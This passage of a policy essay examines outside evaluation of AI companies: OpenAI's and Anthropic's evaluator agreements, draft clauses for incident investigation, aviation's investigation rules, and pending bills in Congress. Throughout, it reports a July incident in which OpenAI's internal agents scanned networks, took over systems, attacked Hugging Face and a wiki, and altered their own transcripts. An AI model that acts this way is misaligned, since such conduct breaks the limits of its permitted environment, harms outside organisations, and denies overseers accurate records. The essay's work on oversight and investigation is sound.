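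Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access, AFP reported. Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gave some of the details. Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

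These pledges are a baseline for judging the later agreements. The pledges were for continuing access, at roughly an employee's level, for people whose job would include examining incidents and the company's own conduct.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). OpenAI said the work would also support its commitments under September's White House accord.

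The table combines OpenAI's post with the evaluators' own announcements, as thezvi and press reports quote or describe them.

| Evaluator | Length | Task | Main limits | Who picks the staff they talk to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The first phase covers one training run | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" | Not specified |
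| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Assess four claims about whether models subvert their developer's controls | Agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and documents | OpenAI approves them in advance |
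| Goodfire | No fixed term announced | Monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | "Deep access", not further defined | Not specified |

Apollo has published the most about its terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it in another way, although Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest.

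The ban on withholding unfavourable data is valuable, but Apollo will find it hard to enforce. Almost any unfavourable log from a training run also contains intellectual property, so OpenAI could nearly always cite a permitted reason for withholding it. To detect a breach, Apollo would need to know what the withheld log contained.

METR has more freedom within a smaller area, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, using the run's checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. A second, broader METR assessment of how well OpenAI's monitoring detects misbehaviour still depended on agreement about its scope.

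Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to outside scrutiny, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish some of what it learns.

These projects are much larger than the Hugging Face investigation. Six people working for four months provide about 500 person-days, compared with 18 for three investigators over six days. The extra time should let Apollo repeat experiments and follow leads that Wijk and colleagues had to drop.

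### Anthropic's program for evaluators

Anthropic published its terms a month earlier, on October 15. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

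Outside evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally privileged communications or model architecture (the design of the model's network). Anthropic worries that architecture could leak because these evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share the architecture after an internal review if the question is important enough.

METR's team is bound by confidentiality agreements and works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

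Other evaluators get less. CNA describes three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
2. The second tier brings more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge in public.
3. The third tier adds employee-like access. METR is the one evaluator Anthropic has named in it.

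Tiered access like this lets a company get to know a new evaluator before giving it sensitive material, but it also lets the company decide who moves up. Anthropic could make the system fairer by publishing the requirements for reaching each tier, so that it can't quietly keep an evaluator in the first tier for writing a critical report.

New terms don't automatically cover reviews already under way. The METR review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out five days after the October announcement, but the reviewers had started earlier and so worked under the old terms.

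Anthropic also said it expects an evaluator to have deep expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. It defines independence as owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture's evaluation work is hard to reconcile with that definition.

### How the terms compare with the pledges

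| What Amodei's pledge included | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing access | Longer-term, with no public end date | Mostly short pilots, with further work planned |
| Employee-like access | Close, apart from three excluded categories | No: selected material, and selected staff for at least two evaluators |
| Checking the company's safety practices | METR can publish findings on them | Not directly, though Transluce may later study how test results affect releases |
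| Reporting incidents | METR can publish findings on them | Only where an incident bears on an agreed question |
| Assessing training | Included, except for architecture | Included for the agreed runs and models |

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge for one evaluator, but OpenAI has not yet kept the one Altman made. OpenAI's agreements provide the most access on training, where Apollo and METR will both see material that outsiders rarely get. They provide the least on the company's own conduct, which OpenAI also kept out of the Hugging Face investigation. As thezvi points out, the evaluators get no access to Slack, where they might have seen how staff discussed a problem at the time.

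OpenAI calls this a first phase and says longer-term embedded work will follow. Apollo also called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. This defence is fair if the next agreements are broader, and it would be more convincing if OpenAI gave a date for employee-like access.

Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access shortly before he left. He asked colleagues why they had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. He was one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, all of whom had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't judge whether the firings were justified, but employees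 who know about them may be more guarded with Apollo.

### METR's October proposal

METR's October proposal for alignment assessments goes well beyond what OpenAI agreed to. It describes a broad survey of how a developer's agents misbehave, to understand the worst they might plausibly do. For experiments, METR would ideally have whatever access "an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wants to examine a company's internal incidents, and used Hugging Face as its example. According to a summary in Tom's Guide, its approach to incidents includes interviewing employees.

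OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's agreed scope is "less expansive" than this. Evaluators can learn a great deal from one training run about how a model learned to cheat, but not whether agents from other runs are misbehaving inside the company or what staff did when they noticed.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more structured method, in which a developer states specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public reports. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, which includes four claims about subversion, follows this design.

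Testing a specific claim makes it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result as a matter of interpretation, but it can miss failures that no claim rules out. If an agent used a stranger's leaked password to finish its work, that would be an incident, yet Apollo might reasonably conclude that the agent had not tried to subvert OpenAI. An open-ended survey like METR's is more likely to find such a case, though it takes longer and gives a less definite answer. Because nobody knows in advance which claim will fail, the broad survey is the better starting point for incidents.

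Neither method is an agreed standard. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators working without uniform rules and with much less power than the companies they assess. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce useful results. That is sensible advice for routine testing, but after an incident it would let the company with the most to lose decide when outsiders investigate and how deeply.

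### Leaks, security and control

AI companies fear that evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals. Reuters reported two measures under discussion in October: having a company's employees watch embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time.

The fear is reasonable. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who had seen both companies' training methods could accidentally reveal one company's methods to the other, for instance by asking an unusually well-informed question. Every extra account is also a security risk because it gives attackers another way in, and attackers have already targeted METR.

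A ban on working at two companies would be manageable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organizations, METR would have to leave one of the two, and the public would lose the only evaluator known to have studied incidents at both. Anthropic's separation of the METR team addresses most of the same risk as a ban would, with fewer drawbacks.

Company observers are a bigger problem, because an employee may be less willing to admit that a team ignored a warning when a colleague is in the room. Observers can stop evaluators from copying files, but company devices that stay on the premises, as in the July pilot, also protect files and don't require anyone to listen to interviews.

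Critics object to a different set of restrictions. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a research team and choose which employees they meet. Mother Jones's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the magazine discloses, but the published terms support its description of Apollo's and Transluce's access. Gyges objects more fundamentally to Anthropic's arrangement because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has under it. Bank examiners get their authority from the law, so a bank can't dismiss them, and Anthropic accepts that its comparison with them is imperfect.

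Most measures that prevent leaks, such as binding agreements, controlled devices and separate teams, leave evaluators free to choose what to investigate. Letting the company choose the witnesses does little to prevent further leaks, since evaluators are already bound to keep what they hear confidential, and it makes their findings much less credible. Vetting evaluators is harder because a company has to be able to reject someone who is a real security risk. It could give its reason to the evaluator's organization, which would then choose a replacement.

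Standing access can also make evaluators less independent. Evaluators who work beside the same people for a year may come to trust them too much. They may also have approved the safeguards that later failed, and would then be investigating their own mistake. Embedded evaluators are well placed to secure the evidence and explain the systems, but someone from another organization should lead the investigation if the embedded evaluators' earlier work is in question.

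### Clauses that would start an investigation automatically

None of the published terms automatically trigger an incident investigation. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest, because METR can already publish findings about incidents there and might be able to start work without a new agreement. But no published term requires Anthropic to tell METR about an incident by a deadline. At OpenAI, investigating an incident outside the agreed models and periods would require new negotiations.

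Companies and evaluators could adapt the following draft clauses:

1. An incident occurs when an agent acts on a system outside its permitted environment, gains permissions that nobody gave it, or disables or evades monitoring, whether or not it does any harm. Behaviour that a test deliberately provokes inside a sealed environment does not count.
2. The company will notify the evaluator within 24 hours of any alert that may meet this definition, even if staff are still assessing it.
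3. The evaluator may also declare an incident, including on the basis of a report from an employee or an affected organization. The company may dispute the declaration but will comply with this agreement in the meantime.
4. From the time of notice, the company will copy affected systems before it wipes or rebuilds them, and will keep the models available for supervised tests.
5. The company will keep at least four evaluators vetted at all times, with working equipment and analysis tools. They will have access to the incident's records within 48 hours of notice.
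6. The evaluator may examine what the agents did, how training contributed, when staff first saw signs of the behaviour and how they responded. It may look back six months and follow related events until it completes its report.
7. The evaluator will choose whom to interview and may do so in private. The company will not penalize an employee for answering.
8. The company will answer each request for records within three working days. It may refuse only to protect customer data, legal privilege or a specific security or trade secret that it describes in writing, and the evaluator may publish the refusal and its general ground.
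9. The company will require contractors that run its tests to record the configuration of every run, and to report any fault that may have affected earlier runs.
10. The company may not end the evaluator's access during an investigation or because of its findings.

Clause 9 comes from a problem that affected two companies. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI evaluation, run with the testing firm Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website because the supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed, including Anthropic's, to the same fault in one test scenario. A record of each run's configuration would have let Irregular quickly tell every customer whether the fault had affected their tests.

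The other clauses might have changed what happened at OpenAI. The June 27 alert about agents scanning the research network would have triggered the first clause, so evaluators would have heard about it by June 28, 13 days before the attack on Hugging Face. They might have agreed with the on-call staff that the run could continue, but they could at least have recorded why. The fourth clause would have required OpenAI to copy the earlier message board, which the investigators never saw, before switching to a fresh version of Artifactory.

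A trigger this sensitive would fire often. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. If each took as much work to investigate as the Hugging Face attack, all 80 would take 1,440 working days, or more than six people working full time for a year. Evaluators should therefore have the right to investigate every incident but be required to investigate only those that reach an outside organization or compromise the company's own controls. For the rest, they could publish how many notices they received and how many they followed up.

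The evaluator could sue a company that broke these terms, but is unlikely to because it needs the company's cooperation. Publicity is a more realistic penalty, so the two sides should publish the agreement the day they sign it, and the evaluator should have the right to announce any breach.

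## Official investigators and the powers they would need

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, can enter the site, take the wreckage, copy the airline's records and question its staff without negotiating terms with the airline. It can also ask a federal court to enforce its demands. The United States has no comparable body for AI incidents.

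### How air accident investigation works

The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, maintains them. Under the current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent future accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Some provisions are standards, which bind a country unless it notifies ICAO that its own rules differ. Others are recommendations, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft describes as advisory.

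An investigation goes through these steps:

1. The country where the accident happened secures the evidence and notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. It must not delay the notice because some details are missing.
2. An authority independent of the aviation regulator appoints a lead investigator, who has unhampered access to the wreckage and all relevant records. The authority decides how far the investigation should go.
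3. If the accident attracts heavy public attention, the authority should publish the established facts within 30 days.
4. The authority sends a draft of its final report to the countries involved, which usually have 30 days to comment. It must either work their comments into the report or, if they prefer, attach them.
5. The authority publishes the final report within 12 months if it can. Otherwise it publishes a progress statement on each anniversary.
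6. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to explain what it is doing about it, or why it will do nothing.

Under the NTSB's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an airline must keep the wreckage, the flight's records and its internal memoranda about an accident until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. The airline may move wreckage only to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public, and it should sketch or photograph the original positions if possible.

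The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 events a year, 2,000 of them in aviation. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency copes by enlisting companies with useful expertise, such as the manufacturer of an engine, as "parties" to an investigation. Parties help gather facts and check the factual reports. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, but they can propose findings, which the NTSB makes public. A company can't send lawyers as its representatives, and it must hand over the findings of any internal review it carries out because of the accident. The NTSB can expel a party that withholds information.

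The rules also let a company mark the pages it believes contain trade secrets and object to their release. The NTSB may still publish those pages if it needs them to support a key finding, a recommendation or its statement of the probable cause, but it must first give the company at least 10 days' notice.

In return, companies get some protection in court. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge threw out a report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, although the other side had argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible. Injured people can still sue, but they need other evidence.

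### Why a board's legal basis matters

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, modeling it on the NTSB, to investigate serious accidental chemical releases at industrial sites. The board can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine companies or write regulations, and its conclusions are inadmissible in suits for damages. President Trump's budget proposals in 2017 and 2025 called for closing it. A budget proposal alone can't abolish a board that Congress established by law, but repeated threats to its funding make it harder to recruit and keep investigators.

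President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. Its members came from government and private companies, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. It still produced useful work. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its cloud email service. It also found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate explanation of the cause and did not correct it for months, until the board had repeatedly asked about it.

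In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members, who were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies and had not yet published a report. The attack on Hugging Face 18 months later would have been an obvious case for such a board, but the board would have had to ask OpenAI for access, as METR did.

### The Hugging Face attack under aviation rules

The table combines the main steps of Annex 13 with the NTSB's rules on companies.

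| Stage | What happened | What aviation-style rules would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | OpenAI saved some systems and wiped others | OpenAI keeps all relevant records and copies systems before cleaning them |
| Starting work | Three outsiders arrived on July 29, after agreeing terms | An official team starts immediately |
| Scope | Seven questions, with evidence mainly from the week of July 7–13 | The investigators decide |
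| Access | OpenAI decided on each request | The investigators can subpoena records and witnesses |
| First account | OpenAI's short notice on July 21 | A factual report by about August 12 |
| Company's comments | Private, and partly about emphasis and tone | A check of the facts, and proposed findings in public |
| Trade secrets | OpenAI decided what to remove | The agency decides after hearing OpenAI's objections |
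| Final report | August 26, 44 days after the attack ended | By July 2027 if possible |
| Remedies | OpenAI chose its own | Formal recommendations, with a reply due in 90 days |

An official investigation would have differed most in scope. Annex 13's template for a final report has a heading for organizational and management information, which can include a company's structure, resources, policies and practices. An official team would therefore have asked, as a matter of routine, why OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27 and why the people in charge of incident response did not hear about the discovery of the message board.

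Official investigators might also have been able to rerun HPIM, the internal model behind most of the attack. The NTSB has exclusive authority to decide when and how anyone tests the evidence. An AI agency with the same authority could order OpenAI to restore the model in a sealed environment and run the experiments that METR and Redwood Research could not.

A duty to preserve evidence would have saved the earlier message board only if the law had treated the apparent takeover of Artifactory on July 5 as an incident in its own right. A duty that began with the July 19 alert would have covered the machines that OpenAI later wiped, but it would have begun too late to save the board.

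Aviation's timetable for final reports is too slow for AI, because a report published in July 2027 could describe a model that OpenAI had stopped using many months before. The 30-day factual report is a better fit, but it would have to avoid conclusions about motive, because METR and Redwood still lacked most of the relevant records on August 12. Annex 13 also requires investigators to recommend urgent fixes at any stage. An AI agency with the same duty could warn other companies about a dangerous test set-up long before it had explained the agents' behaviour.

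### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Aircraft makers have trade secrets too, but investigators can usually describe a broken part without enabling anyone to build the aircraft. A detailed account of how a company trained a model could help a rival, and a stolen copy of the model could be dangerous. The party system would add to the problem, because the NTSB may share one party's confidential information with the others. OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog would all be natural parties to an inquiry into the July attack, and OpenAI would reasonably object to giving its training records to the other two. An AI agency would need to limit each party to the evidence it was helping to interpret, and keep the most sensitive material on the company's premises or in a secure government facility.

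Digital records are easier to copy than wreckage, so investigators can take a complete copy while the company keeps working with the original. But they are also easier to alter, and agents altered some of their transcripts during the July attack. A flight recorder is a separate device built to survive a crash, whereas an AI company's logs may be on the same network that its agents have broken into. The nearest equivalent to a flight recorder would be a legally required record of agents' commands, kept on a separate system that the agents can't reach. OpenAI's transcript system turned out to be separate in this way.

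Finding investigators is a harder problem. The NTSB can ask an airline for a pilot or an engine maker for an engineer, and other manufacturers employ people with similar skills. At an AI company, the experts on a training run may be the few people who designed it, and the NTSB's rules discourage parties from sending anyone directly involved in an accident. METR already finds it hard to recruit people with this expertise. A new agency could borrow specialists from universities, nonprofits and AI companies that had no part in the incident, but it would need a core of permanent staff to judge what they told it.

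Aviation rules require investigation of some events that harm no one. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), an earlier edition of Annex 13, defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and says it differs from an accident "only in the result". Under the current edition, countries must investigate a serious incident if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. A similar rule would suit AI well, because an agent that takes over a company's computers and does nothing harmful with them has still shown that it could cause harm. But ICAO's list of example incidents draws on long experience, and nobody has enough experience of AI incidents to know which ones usually precede a disaster.

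It is also unclear which country should investigate. Annex 13 gives this job first to the country where the aircraft accident happened, but an AI agent can run in one country, belong to a company in a second and damage a server in a third. If the operators of the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over are in Germany, a rule based on where the harm occurred would make German officials responsible, even though nearly all the evidence would be in California. Annex 13 also obliges other countries to give the investigating country relevant information on request. AI investigators have no equivalent treaty, so they would have to rely on ordinary legal cooperation, which is often slow.

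Governments can also have conflicts of interest. In March 2026, ICAO announced guidance under which a country with such a conflict can hand an investigation to another country or invite outside observers. The guidance responds to accidents that may have involved deliberate attacks on aircraft and takes effect in November 2028. Britain would face a similar conflict if it had to investigate the UK AI Security Institute's July incident.

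### Official inquiries in 2026

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has asked many of the questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's scope. He sent OpenAI a letter on September 9 with a deadline of October 1, according to MeriTalk (2026). He asked for a complete timeline, an explanation of why OpenAI continued its evaluations after early signs of unauthorized activity, and information about a second wave of attacks on OpenAI's own systems. He also asked why the outside investigators had received limited access to some records and models. His document requests cover source code, logs, internal communications and the agreements governing the investigators' work.

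A letter is only a request, although a Senate committee can follow it with a subpoena. Hawley's inquiry also has a different purpose from a safety investigation. In his letter, he already accuses OpenAI of knowing about the agents' behaviour and letting the tests go on, and he asks who is liable when AI "goes rogue". OpenAI's account of the June 27 alert gives him good reason to ask, but it doesn't establish what the on-call staff understood at the time. Those staff will probably choose their words carefully if they expect a senator to use what they say to assign blame.

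The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure can't have prompted the inquiry. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, but it uses those documents to decide whether a company broke the law. It could close the inquiry without publishing an account of an incident's causes.

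The White House accord of September 29 relies on auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. An auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work as described. Such a check might have uncovered OpenAI's weak escalation process before July. After an incident, though, the company would still decide whether to let the auditor investigate. The outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have more legal force, but they too check compliance with general duties.

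### What the bills in Congress would allow

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the federal bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four co-sponsors, and it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that the attack on Hugging Face could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

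The bill would make many more incidents reportable. Under the three state laws, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident with no such condition. The July attack would almost certainly qualify, and Anthropic's break-ins probably would too. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could still argue that agents which stopped when their test ended were never out of its control.

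Companies would send their reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes no agency or team that would investigate the reports. The closest thing to an investigative power would belong to "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the Under Secretary would license. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. It would continuously assess the developer's risk management and could see unredacted records at any time.

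That access is much better than METR had at OpenAI, and a verifier could use it to examine an incident. But the developer would choose the verifier, and the bill gives the verifier a reason to avoid finding its own mistakes. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier that investigated an incident and found something it had missed could therefore lose its license. The rule is likely to encourage careful checks before an incident, but somebody else should investigate afterwards.

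The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. A full order would require a written finding, which the Secretary would have to defend at a hearing if the developer objected. Trahan's summary doesn't explain who would gather the evidence. An incident agency could supply it, as long as the agency did not also decide whether to issue the order.

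The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting, outside audits and related matters, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If it passed as written, a state that wanted to create an investigation board might face a legal challenge, although the bill would not create a federal board.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, focuses on stopping models. Large developers would have to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). These developers would also have to report incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan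 bill*, the maximum penalty for defying an emergency shutdown order would be $20 million a day, and the power would apply when a "deployed" model causes catastrophic harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) includes loss-of-control events among the triggers. Depending on how the final text defines these terms, the Act might not cover an internal prototype like HPIM.

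None of these accounts of the Kill Switch Act mentions a power to investigate. That is a weakness, because a hurried shutdown can destroy evidence by resetting containers or deleting temporary files. A shutdown order should require the company to save the agents' state first, unless the delay would be dangerous.

Moran has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to tell the government about safety incidents. However, a reporting duty alone would leave developers to explain the causes themselves.

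### Designing an AI investigation agency

Aviation law suggests requiring the agency to investigate some incidents and letting it choose whether to investigate others. Investigation should be mandatory when AI agents get into another organization's systems without permission, seriously injure someone, or take control of their developer's own infrastructure. The agency should be free to investigate anything else, including events reported by victims or employees. Having to investigate every minor incident would overwhelm a small staff. But if the agency could act only after proven harm, it would be too late to investigate the cases from which it could learn the most about what could go wrong next.

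The duty to preserve evidence should begin when a company's staff or monitoring tools first detect a possible incident, even if nobody has yet decided how serious it is. The NTSB's exceptions would work well here. A company could disconnect a machine to protect the public, as an airline can move wreckage for the same reason, but it should copy the machine before wiping it. The duty should cover the logs, the model, its prompts, the scorer and the relevant training records.

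The agency would need the NTSB's power to subpoena documents and witnesses, and the right to order supervised reruns of a model. These powers must extend beyond AI developers, or the agency would have to rely on voluntary cooperation from everyone else who holds evidence. In the July attack, Hugging Face also held relevant records, and other incidents began in a contractor's test environment.

The agency should be independent of whichever office licenses verifiers or approves safety rules, since those rules may be among the causes of an incident. Congress should establish it by statute, so that a department can't simply dismiss its members, as Homeland Security dismissed the members of the cyber board. A levy on large developers, at a rate fixed by law, could protect it from yearly budget fights. The agency need not be expensive. Fifty staff, at an assumed $400,000 each, would cost $20 million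 a year, and computing for ten investigations as large as the one at OpenAI would add $4 million. The total is about an eighth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in expanding evaluation.

The agency should publish a short factual account within 30 days and a full report within perhaps six months. It should decide what to redact, using the NTSB's rule on trade secrets. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have argued that details of HPIM's training were too sensitive to publish, but investigators would have decided, and could have released a detail that a key finding depended on. Details that would help someone carry out an attack or build a dangerous model need stronger protection than ordinary commercial secrets.

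Staff need protection from their employer and from the public. Anyone the NTSB interviews can bring one representative, who may be a lawyer but may not argue for the employer's interests. Annex 13 forbids investigators to publish the names of the people involved. An AI law should also ban companies from dismissing or punishing employees for answering the agency's questions, even if no company lawyer approved the answers. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026), the Great American AI Act, a draft law that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, included whistleblower protections. Their summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention any.

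### Would compulsion make companies less candid?

OpenAI let investigators in and Anthropic searched its old transcripts, though no law required either to do so. A company that expected a subpoena after every discovery might search less thoroughly for incidents. Its lawyers might tell staff to write less down, and it might share with investigators only what the law required. This concern has some basis, since companies have already shared some incidents with METR only anonymously.

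Aviation rules compel people to give evidence but limit how others can use it. Annex 13 protects witness statements, cockpit recordings and investigators' internal opinions from use for purposes other than investigation, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than the likely harm to future investigations. It explains that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if their words are used for purposes unrelated to safety. The bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits works similarly. A company must still produce its records but has less to fear from an honest conclusion about them.

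An AI agency could publish more raw evidence than air accident investigators do. Annex 13 keeps cockpit voice recordings from the public partly because pilots would object to having their conversations broadcast, a concern that doesn't apply to an AI agent's transcript. Investigators would have to remove users' private data and dangerous technical details, but could then release most of the rest. What engineers said in interviews would stay confidential.

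These protections would make it harder for victims to sue. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, for example, it could not rely on the official report and would have to establish the same facts again. That seems reasonable for a large company with its own logs and security staff, but it would be harsh on the volunteers who run a small wiki. The law could let victims obtain the underlying logs while keeping witness statements and the agency's conclusions out of court.

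Legal protection won't help if a company avoids finding incidents. To prevent that, the law would need to set minimum standards for monitoring and penalize a company more heavily for an incident it should have noticed than for one it found and reported itself. Minor incidents could go through a separate, confidential channel. American pilots already report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. An AI version could collect the small failures that companies now share only in private, while investigators could still issue subpoenas for events like the attack on Hugging Face.
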